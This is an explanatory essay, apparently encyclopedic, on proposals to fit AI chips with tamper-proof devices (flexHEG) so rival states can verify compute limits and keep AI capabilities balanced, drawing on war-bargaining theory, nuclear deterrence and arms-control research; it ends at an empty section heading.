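# Preserving an international balance of power through hardware-enabled AI governance

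## What is being proposed, and where did the idea come from?

Hardware-enabled AI governance means using security features on computer chips to check or limit what people do with artificial intelligence. Some researchers propose that rival states use it to keep their AI capabilities comparable. Each state would fit the AI chips in its data centres with a device that the other states trust. The states could use these devices to prove to one another that they were keeping to shared limits, or to give each other a veto over the largest AI projects. If it worked, no state could pull far ahead without the others' knowledge or consent, and none would need to attack a rival for fear that the rival was about to become unbeatable.

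*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the idea. It is the last of three reports on flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a proposed chip security system. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case, where it could certify what the chip has done or stop the chip from breaking a rule.

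A balance of power is a distribution of strength among states in which none can dominate the others. Aarne and Petrie use "balance of power guarantee" to mean an assurance that AI development will not let one state get far ahead of the others in overall capability. The guarantee is meant to prevent a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that one state could get its way against all others and keep that position. Aarne and Petrie write of upholding the current balance, so a state that is somewhat ahead today could stay somewhat ahead. The states would have to negotiate how large a lead is too large, which Aarne and Petrie expect could be difficult.

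### Why chips are the point of control

An AI model learns its behaviour from data during training. Using the trained model, whether to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both require compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. Engineers count the computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

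Training compute and inference compute both affect the balance of power between states. Training compute largely determines how capable a state's best model is, and the compute left for inference determines how many copies of that model the state can run at once.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Governments have begun to base rules on training compute. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). A later order revoked it in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act still places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

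Compute is one of three technical ingredients of AI. The other two, data and algorithms, are information, and so is a finished model. Anyone who obtains information can copy it at almost no cost. The US government faced this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect it. Frontier developers also need so many chips that they are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

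Outsiders can count chips roughly. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of public databases, draws on company accounts and customs records. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia produced about 550,000 H100 and H200 chips in the first quarter of 2024, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 467,000 to 647,000. For the same quarter, it estimates that Huawei produced 100,000 Ascend 910B chips, but warns against taking the error range too literally because it isn't based on a revenue model. The count is therefore least reliable for Chinese chips, the ones an American negotiator would most want counted accurately.

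Few firms make or own the chips. Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. ASML still had that monopoly in October 2026, according to *次の10年もASML「1強」／折れたTSMCとサムスン* (2026), an article in the Japanese monthly FACTA. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

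The choke points lie mainly in the United States and its partner countries. This imbalance matters more for a balance of power than for most other uses of chip controls. A handful of friendly governments could put security features on nearly every leading chip, but China might find it hard to see the result as neutral. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a country with its own chip factories could also go back to making chips without the device.

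Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. A satellite can find a data centre, but the building looks much the same whether the machines inside are training a frontier model or serving web pages. An inspector who saw enough to be sure would probably also see valuable secrets. Ideally, a neutral third party would do the checking and report only the result. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of the three flexHEG reports, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) doubt that the major powers would trust any institution to do this, and propose a device on the chip as a substitute. It would examine the work locally and release a statement such as "this model took less than the agreed amount of FLOP to train", without revealing the exact figure or the model's design.

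Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs could govern only the most compute-intensive frontier of AI. Specialised models can be dangerous with little compute, and some chips will always remain outside any scheme. These limits matter less for preserving a balance of power than for a goal such as stopping terrorists, because what rivals fear is a lead at the frontier.

### From export controls to a shared lock

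The idea of building rules into chips began as a way to enforce one country's policy. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, started from the weaknesses of US export controls on AI chips. Broad controls hurt American firms, and smugglers were already getting round them. A chip that needed a regularly renewed licence to keep working would let officials target particular users instead. CNAS pointed out that much of the technology already existed. iPhones use on-chip checks to refuse unauthorised applications, and Google uses similar features to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The report mentioned international agreements on large training runs as a later application. Onni Aarne, who wrote it with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, went on to co-write the flexHEG reports.

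RAND, another American research organisation, published a study by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues in the same month, January 2024, also on export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes two of the study's designs. In one, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. In the other, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of pre-approved partners, which makes it hard to assemble a large cluster from smuggled parts.

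Under schemes like these, one government or manufacturer holds the key. A month later, Sastry and colleagues discussed an alternative in which a risky training run could start only after several parties had each approved it with a cryptographic signature. They presented this as one of many options and said they disagreed among themselves about which were desirable.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as "davidad", made joint control central to a design. A short memo of August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set out the aim of a chip that could check its own compliance with rules from a multilateral process, and that nobody could tamper with without destroying it. In an interim report later that month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) explained how states would share control. Every change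 to the device's software would need signatures from *k* out of *n* authorised parties. The choice of *k* is a political decision, because it determines how many parties it takes to block a change. If five states hold keys, a threshold of four lets any two of them block a change, and a threshold of five gives every state a veto.

Dalrymple's original proposal was also designed for privacy. The device would apply the rules by itself and report to nobody, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The memo offered this as a way to avoid chip registries and human inspections. By April 2025, when the three full reports appeared, Petrie and colleagues (Dalrymple among them) had concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip cannot observe its user's intentions, many safety properties are too vague to test automatically, and nobody should trust a new device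 to be flawless. Occasional physical inspections would probably be necessary, and inspectors need a register of where the chips are. The reports also widened the concept to include devices that only verify and never block anything. These changes made the proposal less elegant and more like ordinary arms control with better instruments.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, commissioned the three reports. Dalrymple and co-author Nora Ammann gave ARIA as their affiliation in the interim report.

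Balance of power is only one of the purposes that the reports discuss. Aarne and Petrie list four problems that flexHEGs might ease:

- malicious use of AI by rogue actors;
- loss of human control over frontier systems;
- unsafe use of AI in weapons;
- threats to strategic stability and the balance of power, including the risky things that states might do to prevent or secure a dominant position.

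The 2024 memo listed seven regulatory capabilities, including limits on training runs and mandatory testing, but did not present parity between states as the goal of any of them. Even the 2025 report covers balance of power guarantees in only about two of its nearly sixty pages, and much of the proposal lacks detail as a result. Aarne and Petrie treat the balance of power separately because an agreement could solve the other three problems completely and still leave states afraid of a rival's growing lead.

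The proposal is a sketch of several schemes that states could combine. States might cap training compute or models' scores on capability tests. They might also share their leading models, veto one another's largest projects, or move all frontier development into a joint programme. Some of these schemes hardly depend on the new hardware. For example, a ceiling on each country's total data-centre compute would need only good tracking of the chip supply chain. FlexHEGs matter most where a state has to prove something about a particular computation or make a binding commitment in advance.

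### What the proposal is not

A balance of power guarantee would differ in purpose from export controls, which also use chips. The controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 deny China advanced chips to slow its progress and so protect the US lead, which a balance of power guarantee would limit. The two policies could use nearly identical hardware, but they differ in who holds the keys and whom the rules bind. An operating licence that only Washington can renew is an instrument of export control. A licence that Washington and Beijing must both renew, on the chips of both countries, gives each government leverage over the other.

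The two policies may still share a history. Petrie and colleagues expect US export rules and commercial demand for secure models to pay for much of the early development, with international use coming later. This could plausibly produce working hardware, but China would have to accept a device that was developed to restrict it.

The proposal also differs from a halt to AI development, for which others have designed hardware. Ansari, for example, describes a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine FLOP caps, offline licences and chip registries. States could maintain a balance while capabilities rose quickly, provided that they rose for everyone. Under the veto scheme, Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to block each other's projects regularly; the threat would give a lagging state leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share. A halt might not produce a balance, because a freeze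 at today's levels would leave today's leader ahead. The proposal would amount to a halt only if states set their common ceiling at the existing frontier.

A leading state could also try to reassure its rivals by showing credibly that it will not use its advantage to overpower them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists flexHEGs as a possible tool for this. But such restraint only limits what the leader does with its advantage and leaves the advantage in place.

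No system like the one Aarne and Petrie describe exists. The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, and the interim report mentioned a demonstration unit, built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, that was not meant to meet the full security requirements. In April 2026 Ansari still classed flexHEG as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Ansari gave a lower rating, speculative, to joint cryptographic control of training runs, on which the veto schemes depend. For on-chip controls in general, Ansari repeats the CNAS estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take four more years before enough of the world's chips carried them. On those figures, a programme that began in December 2026 would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, but a device that has to withstand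 a rival state's engineers is harder to develop than most on-chip controls.

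## Why might a large lead in AI cause a war, and would parity prevent one?

Governments would have little reason to spend years developing such devices unless a large lead in AI were dangerous in itself. The argument that it is dangerous combines a forecast about technology with an older theory of why states fight.

A small lead in AI could grow because AI can speed up AI research. Aarne and Petrie observed in April 2025 that AI systems already appeared to be accelerating the search for better algorithms. The leading state would have better AI research assistants than its rivals, so it would improve its models faster, and the improved models would widen the gap further. While this growth stays exponential, the rivals may find it practically impossible to catch up. The same systems could also speed up military research until the leader found a way round its rivals' deterrents, meaning their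 ability to punish an attack so severely that nobody attempts one.

A lagging government that expected this might attack while its forces could still fight effectively. This would be a preventive war, meaning one started to prevent a rival from growing stronger. Aarne and Petrie add that fear of the same feedback loop could lead states to take risks as they rush to start their own.

Every step in this chain is open to doubt. Even if the technology developed as forecast, the two sides might not fight. War is ruinous, so a leader and a laggard who both understood the situation should prefer to negotiate.

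### Why the two sides might fail to strike a bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when some division of whatever they dispute would leave both better off. He found two main answers. First, states may hide their true strength or resolve and have good reason to bluff about both. Second, they may see a bargain that both prefer to war but be unable to rely on it, because one side will later have the power and motive to break it and no higher authority will enforce it. Fearon traced preventive war to this second problem, called a commitment problem, rather than to uneven growth in itself. If a rising state could bind itself to treat its rival well later, its rise would give the rival no reason to attack.

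In an example with invented numbers, two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The stronger state is declining. If it goes to war now, it has a 0.6 probability of winning the prize for both periods, and it would lose 0.1 from the fighting either way. War now is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to it.

Suppose the declining state keeps the peace instead. Its rival can concede at most the whole of today's prize, worth 1. By the second period, the declining state's chance of winning has dropped to 0.1, so a war would be worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0 to it, and the rival can safely offer it nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.0 to the declining state. It does better by attacking at once, even though its rival would give up everything it has today to avoid a war.

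War gives the rival 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, minus its own costs. Both states would do better with a split that gave the declining state 1.15 and the rival 0.85. But the declining state could collect at most 1 of its 1.15 today, and would have to trust the rival for the remaining 0.15 later, when it could no longer force the rival to hand it over.

Changing the numbers shows what the result depends on. The table assumes that a war costs the declining state the same in either period.

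| Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Cost of war | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Peace |

A state that starts at 0.6 has to expect a fall below 0.2 before war becomes the better option. A fall to 0.3 would be serious but would still leave room for a deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when a shift in power is both large and rapid. The same mechanism lies behind preventive wars, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips plausibly belong in the last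 group, since a state that concedes them will face a stronger rival later.

Powell (2004) had earlier identified three conditions that together cause the breakdown in coups, civil wars and wars between states: resources are limited, the parties cannot commit to future transfers, and their relative strength is changing fast. In the example, relaxing any one of the three would restore peace. A leading state that credibly promised restraint would address the inability to commit. A balance of power guarantee would address the change in strength by keeping the declining state's later chance near 0.6, and peace could then offer that state as much as 1.5.

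In the fourth row of the table, a state that is weak in both periods also has no reason to attack. This weakens the case for parity, because in this model war is caused by a coming shift in power, and a stable imbalance is as peaceful as stable parity.

### Would the shift be large and fast enough?

How an AI lead affects the risk of war depends partly on how capabilities improve. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares two extremes. If capabilities improve gradually as states add resources, a lagging state loses by attacking and would suffer no unacceptable harm by waiting. If capabilities jump, so that a small lead quickly becomes decisive, the lagging state may expect waiting to harm it more than a war would. The paper places "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity, between these extremes.

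Pruet and colleagues use submarines to illustrate an abrupt shift. A nuclear power's submarines protect it against a surprise attack because an enemy can't find them and so can't destroy them all. In their thought experiment, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, and the field advances by about a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines first deployed, detection science would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's service life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but the example shows how a general speed-up in science could threaten a nuclear deterrent even if no one set out to build a weapon against it.

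The paper gives two further reasons why a small lead could matter a great deal. Frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks together, so whoever reaches one threshold first will probably reach many others first too. The benefits can also arrive suddenly. In military planning, some moves look attractive until a planner looks far enough ahead to see the trap. Once one side's AI can reliably look further ahead than the other's, it can set traps that the other cannot avoid, so a modest lead in capability would have a large effect on results.

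However, a discovery has to become a weapon before it changes the balance of power. A country has to build factories, train soldiers and make thousands of small decisions about design and use. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, applies this to war, arguing that the more slowly AI spreads through a country's economy and armed forces, the more its rivals can feel they still have time to catch up. Pruet and colleagues also leave open whether ten times as much AI compute would let a country make discoveries decisively faster, and until that is known, nobody can say how large a compute gap would be dangerous.

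A faster shift in power is more dangerous only up to a point, because a laggard can start a preventive war only if it sees the shift in time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges that a rise to superintelligence over months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough might not, but the paper says such a jump would be surprising given the fairly steady trend so far. The danger therefore seems greatest when the change is too fast for negotiation to keep up but slow enough for a rival to act on. A rise over months or years could easily fall within that range.

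### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

In the last row of the table, the cost of war rises to 0.5, and the reason to attack disappears. A nuclear war would do far more damage than any prize in the example is worth. Nuclear weapons also limit what a leader could later do to a laggard, because the laggard could still destroy the leader's cities. So the case for expecting preventive war between nuclear powers depends heavily on the belief that AI will undo nuclear deterrence.

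Fearon, whose earlier work supplied the theory, rejects that belief in an essay for a RAND collection on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of task. The contributors to the collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), disagree with one another about much of the argument. Fearon argues that an AI leader could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying or disabling all of a rival's weapons before the rival could use them, or by building a nearly perfect defence.

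A disarming strike would have to neutralize submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could also take simple countermeasures, such as adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or choosing among plans by tossing a coin, since a computer would lack the information to predict the result. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could put them in Lake Qinghai.

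Even a perfect missile shield would not stop other forms of attack, such as bombs smuggled into the leading state's cities in advance. States already look for ways around defences. Russian concern about American missile defence appears to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

Fearon writes that "in the pre-nuclear world, the term balance of power meant something," implying that it means less now. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares great-power conflict before 1945 to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually won, and conflict since then to an auction, in which states bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a side with better forces. If Fearon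 is right, an AI lead could make a country much richer and better armed without giving it the power to conquer China or the United States.

The argument has limits, some of which Fearon admits. AI might still determine who wins a conflict over territory that is not vital to one of the nuclear powers. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Partial gains against a deterrent would also set off a costly and dangerous arms race, and in a crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike first. The countermeasures also take time. A navy cannot move its submarines into a lake in a week, and a government that had just discovered its submarines were visible might not feel safe while it looked for an alternative.

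Fearon makes a strong case against a leader being able to disarm a nuclear rival with confidence. *Demonstrating Restraint* and IAPS express similar doubts about whether AI could deliver a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear state. Fearon's case is weaker against the possibility that a laggard merely suspects its deterrent is becoming unreliable.

### Leaders act on what they believe

A government could start a war over AI even if its beliefs about the technology were wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that leaders' expectations matter more for stability than how close anyone is to AGI. Fear of a disarming strike could drive a rival to act even if such a strike were technically impossible. Mueller points to Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI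 race might plausibly feel the same desperation.

Rival governments may also mistake the power of American AI companies, which build the leading American models, for the power of the US government. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research finding that after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the best human players of Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Mueller worries that AI companies make rivals' fears worse, because they have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do and much more influence over public expectations than the government.

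A preventive attack need not look like a war at first. The methods Mueller lists include missile strikes on data centres, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. Some strategists would use the threat of sabotage as a standing deterrent. In the table's terms, secrecy lowers the cost of attacking. With the other numbers unchanged, attacking is worthwhile whenever its cost is below 0.2. Nuclear weapons do much to discourage large, obvious strikes, but Mueller is certain that some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. However, operations that are easy to hide usually achieve less, and one that was discovered could grow into the larger war that both sides wanted to avoid.

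A country that is behind in AI has practical reasons not to attack the leader. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. China might also prefer to follow closely behind. Mueller suggests that Beijing could let American companies do the pioneering work, steal or copy the results and then put them to better use. Destroying American laboratories would undermine that strategy.

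Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, give the most direct assessment of these pressures. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash worked through three scenarios in which preventive pressure might end in war. Clark's newsletter quotes RAND's version of the study on the four variables that they weigh:

- how the balance of power is likely to shift;
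- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the same theory, starting from Fearon's 1995 article, but finds a significant risk of war before any state completes a superintelligence. The disagreement is mostly about how large a shift in power to expect and how well an attack could prevent it, neither of which can be determined from the theory alone.

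Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This result fits the theory as well as the usual argument, in which the laggard attacks. A state that alone possesses AGI and sees a rival about to match it is a declining power. It is then at its strongest, and it may have new weapons that make an attack look easy and effective. If they are right, reassuring laggards would address the smaller part of the danger.

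### Does it help to know who is ahead?

If perceptions drive the risk, better information should reduce it, as Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection. She sees the long approach to AGI as the most dangerous time, because governments can't tell how far their rivals have come or what they intend. Outsiders could count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. She proposes moving through the approach quickly and visibly, using compute tracking, hardware audits and measurements of energy use to show what each side is doing.

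Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is part of the danger. Competing companies already cut corners on safety, and the balance between them can change within weeks. A state that believed its deterrent was about to fail might feel an "imperative to strike first", and rapid progress would leave it less time to check whether it was right. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On Brundage's timetable the ambiguous period is already short, which somewhat weakens Kreps's case for shortening it.

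Uncertainty can also hold states back from war. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect leads in AI to be brief and hard to measure, which they think reduces the incentive for dramatic action. A government that doubts whether its rival is ahead, or will stay ahead, has less reason to gamble on war. In Powell's account of the 1930s, better information made war more likely. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for years and kept making concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident about what kind of adversary it faced, and concluded that it would rather fight than satisfy Hitler.

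Chip technology that only verifies what a rival is doing would reassure a lagging state if its fears were exaggerated, but would confirm those fears if they were accurate. In that case, only a limit on the lead or a binding promise about its use would remove the reason to attack.

### Is an equal balance safer than an unequal one?

According to the theory of commitment problems, a steady balance of power weakens the motive for preventive war even if the balance is unequal. Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether equality helps prevent war. Balance-of-power theorists argue that it does, because when two states are evenly matched, neither can be confident of winning, so neither attacks.

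The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed the opposite in the 1950s. His idea became known as power transition theory, and he developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They argued that a clearly dominant state keeps the peace, because the international order already suits it and weaker states can't hope to defeat it. In their view, war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger reaches parity, because both sides can then imagine winning.

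The theories also disagree about who attacks. In Organski and Kugler's account, the rising challenger usually starts the war. In the models of Fearon and Powell, a rising state should wait because its position improves every year, and the declining state attacks. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) regard this as a weakness of those models, because Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they went to war in the Second World War. They also note that earlier theories do not treat a country's growth as dependent on the international economy. That omission could matter for AI, because a country that is catching up today may still expect to fall behind if its rivals control the chips it needs, and it might then behave like a declining power.

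Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) proposes a resolution to this dispute, using a model in which two states bargain over territory and neither knows exactly how much the other would endure in a war. A stronger state demands more, but its opponent knows it is weaker and concedes more. In the model, therefore, neither equality nor dominance in itself makes war less likely. War is least likely when the division of benefits matches the distribution of power, and the risk grows with the mismatch.

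In Powell's 2006 article, a state is dissatisfied if *p*(1 − *d*) > *q*, where *p* is its chance of winning a war, *d* is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy, and *q* is the share it already holds. Suppose war destroys a tenth of the prize. A state with an even chance of winning can expect 0.45 from war. If it holds only 0.3, it would rather fight than accept the existing division, even though the two sides are equally powerful. Now suppose one state has a 0.8 chance of winning and holds 0.75. It can expect 0.72 from war, so it prefers to keep what it has. Its weaker neighbour holds 0.25 and can expect 0.18 from war, so it is content too.

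Applied to AI, this favours preserving roughly today's balance over making everyone equal. If an agreement raised a lagging state to equality with the leader and so strengthened it militarily, but left borders, alliances and spheres of influence unchanged, that state would have new power without new benefits, and might start to demand some. Aarne and Petrie refer to upholding the current balance, which avoids this problem better than "parity" does. But preserving the balance only works if the division of benefits already roughly matches the division of power, and China's claim to Taiwan suggests that Beijing may not think it does.

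### Evidence from past wars

In an early statistical study of whether parity prevents war, *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972), J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey measured at five-year intervals how evenly the major powers shared population, industrial capacity and military strength. They compared this with how much war those powers went on to fight. A more even distribution was associated with less war in the nineteenth century but more in the twentieth.

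Organski and Kugler studied pairs of leading states from the later nineteenth century to 1975, using national product as their measure of power. Among the strongest contenders, they found no wars when one side was clearly ahead, or when the two were nearly equal and neither was overtaking the other. When one was overtaking the other, war occurred in half of the cases. The cases were few and included both world wars, so interpreting one or two conflicts differently could change the pattern considerably.

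Bremer later studied a much larger sample in *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), which covers every pair of states in every year from 1816 to 1965, more than 200,000 observations in all. Bremer estimated how each of several conditions affected the likelihood of war breaking out, controlling for the others. War was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger, as power transition theory predicts. But this mattered less than several other conditions, including whether the two states shared a border and whether they were allies.

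These studies give little support to the idea that equality by itself prevents war, and Bremer's results count against it. Organski and Kugler's findings are more encouraging for a balance of power guarantee, because equal powers in their study stayed at peace when their relative power was stable. Their results fit Fearon and Powell's view that the danger comes from changes in relative power, though the two theories disagree about which side attacks. None of the three studies directly tests Powell's 1996 argument. That would require a measure of who benefits from the existing order, which is much harder to obtain than figures for steel production and troop numbers.

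We don't know how well these findings apply to AI. Most of the wars in the data were before 1945, when a state's survival depended on the size of its armies, and Fearon's point about nuclear weapons suggests that equality may matter less now than it did then. Power could also shift faster with AI. Germany took decades to overtake Britain in industrial output, while the AI feedback loop could produce a comparable change in a few years.

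### The route to a balance

States would have to reach a balance of power before they could preserve one, and reaching it carries its own risk. If one state already had a commanding lead, an agreement to close the gap would make it the declining power. It would be giving up a strong position in return for a promise of good treatment later, which is the kind of bargain that fails in the worked example. Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies is consistent with this. A balance of power guarantee therefore looks safest if states adopt it before any of them has a large lead.

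Waiting also hurts the laggard because the arms and economic strength it could use to press for an agreement lose value as the gap grows. Pruet and colleagues describe the leader's choice as one between racing ahead and accepting an agreement that preserves rough parity. They add that a leader would want to keep its lead even without military fears, because AI has so many other uses. Whether both sides would sign an agreement and keep to it depends on what each expects to gain.

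States could also reach parity without an agreement, through an arms race that neither side wins. Powell's 2006 article explains how this could lead to war even if the balance of power isn't shifting. If two states must spend heavily forever to deter each other, one of them may decide that a war to end the threat would be cheaper. An agreed limit that each side could verify would cost less to maintain, so it would weaken this motive for war.

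Even a perfect agreement on AI would cover only part of the balance of power. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even if every state had equally capable general-purpose AI, destabilising shifts could still come from elsewhere. Two states with identical models may differ in how many copies they can run, what factories they can use and how quickly their armed forces adopt new tools. A lagging state would have to consider all of these to judge whether it was safe, and a chip can provide evidence about only some of them.

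## How could a chip prove or enforce a promise between states?

A government that wants evidence about a rival's AI programme could ask to send inspectors, but arms control has often failed over inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms and let each other check, when arms races are so expensive that they should usually gain by doing so. The puzzle is like the one Fearon raised about war. Coe and Vaynman answer that inspections tend to reveal more than whether a state is cheating. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

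In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. In each period, the secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and everyone can then see the result. If it fails, the watching state still detects the attempt with probability τ. The chance of exposure in any period is λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1 and better monitoring raises τ from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance of exposure rises from 0.28 to 0.82. Ignoring the cost of arming, a deal can hold if the waste it avoids is worth at least a fraction λ ÷ [λ + τ(1 − λ)] of what the arming state would gain from success. Better monitoring cuts that fraction from 36 per cent to 12 per cent, so many more deals become possible.

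But monitoring may also give the watching state a military advantage. If the advantage is large enough, that state is better off breaking the deal and using what it has learned. The two states may then find no level of openness that satisfies both.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor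 from outside. Earlier scholars put more blame on domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks had a valid argument only because neither government would accept thorough inspections.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that satellites and AI can make a treaty easier to monitor, but a tool that also improves espionage makes transparency more dangerous. A chip that reported all its activity to a foreign government would be such a tool.

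### The dead zone and the cartel

AI is unusually hard to inspect. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but computations leave no physical trace, as *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by estimating how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb, but nobody can predict AI progress well enough to schedule AI inspections this way.

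In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe studied how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects the chances of cooperation. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell military AI from civilian AI, and AI is used in so much of the economy and the armed forces that a close look would expose far more than the treaty covered. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces.

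Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, rather than try to limit AI itself. Members might put cryptographic watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips, or require them to produce explanations that a person can follow. Outsiders would have to meet the same standards to obtain the members' military AI.

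Long-range rockets offer a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened silos and left the launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

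A cartel would help a government see what AI weapons its rival had, but it would not stop the rival from pulling ahead. According to Vaynman and Volpe, it would also work only if any secret lead is short, the rules do not expose corporate secrets, and the first state to reach AGI does not gain a massive advantage over its adversaries. The last condition assumes that the danger a balance of power guarantee is supposed to prevent does not exist. If a lead could be decisive, states would need to verify general-purpose AI after all, which Vaynman and Volpe expect would require disclosing algorithms and training data. The flexHEG proposal tries to show that states could verify it without that disclosure.

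### Inside the device

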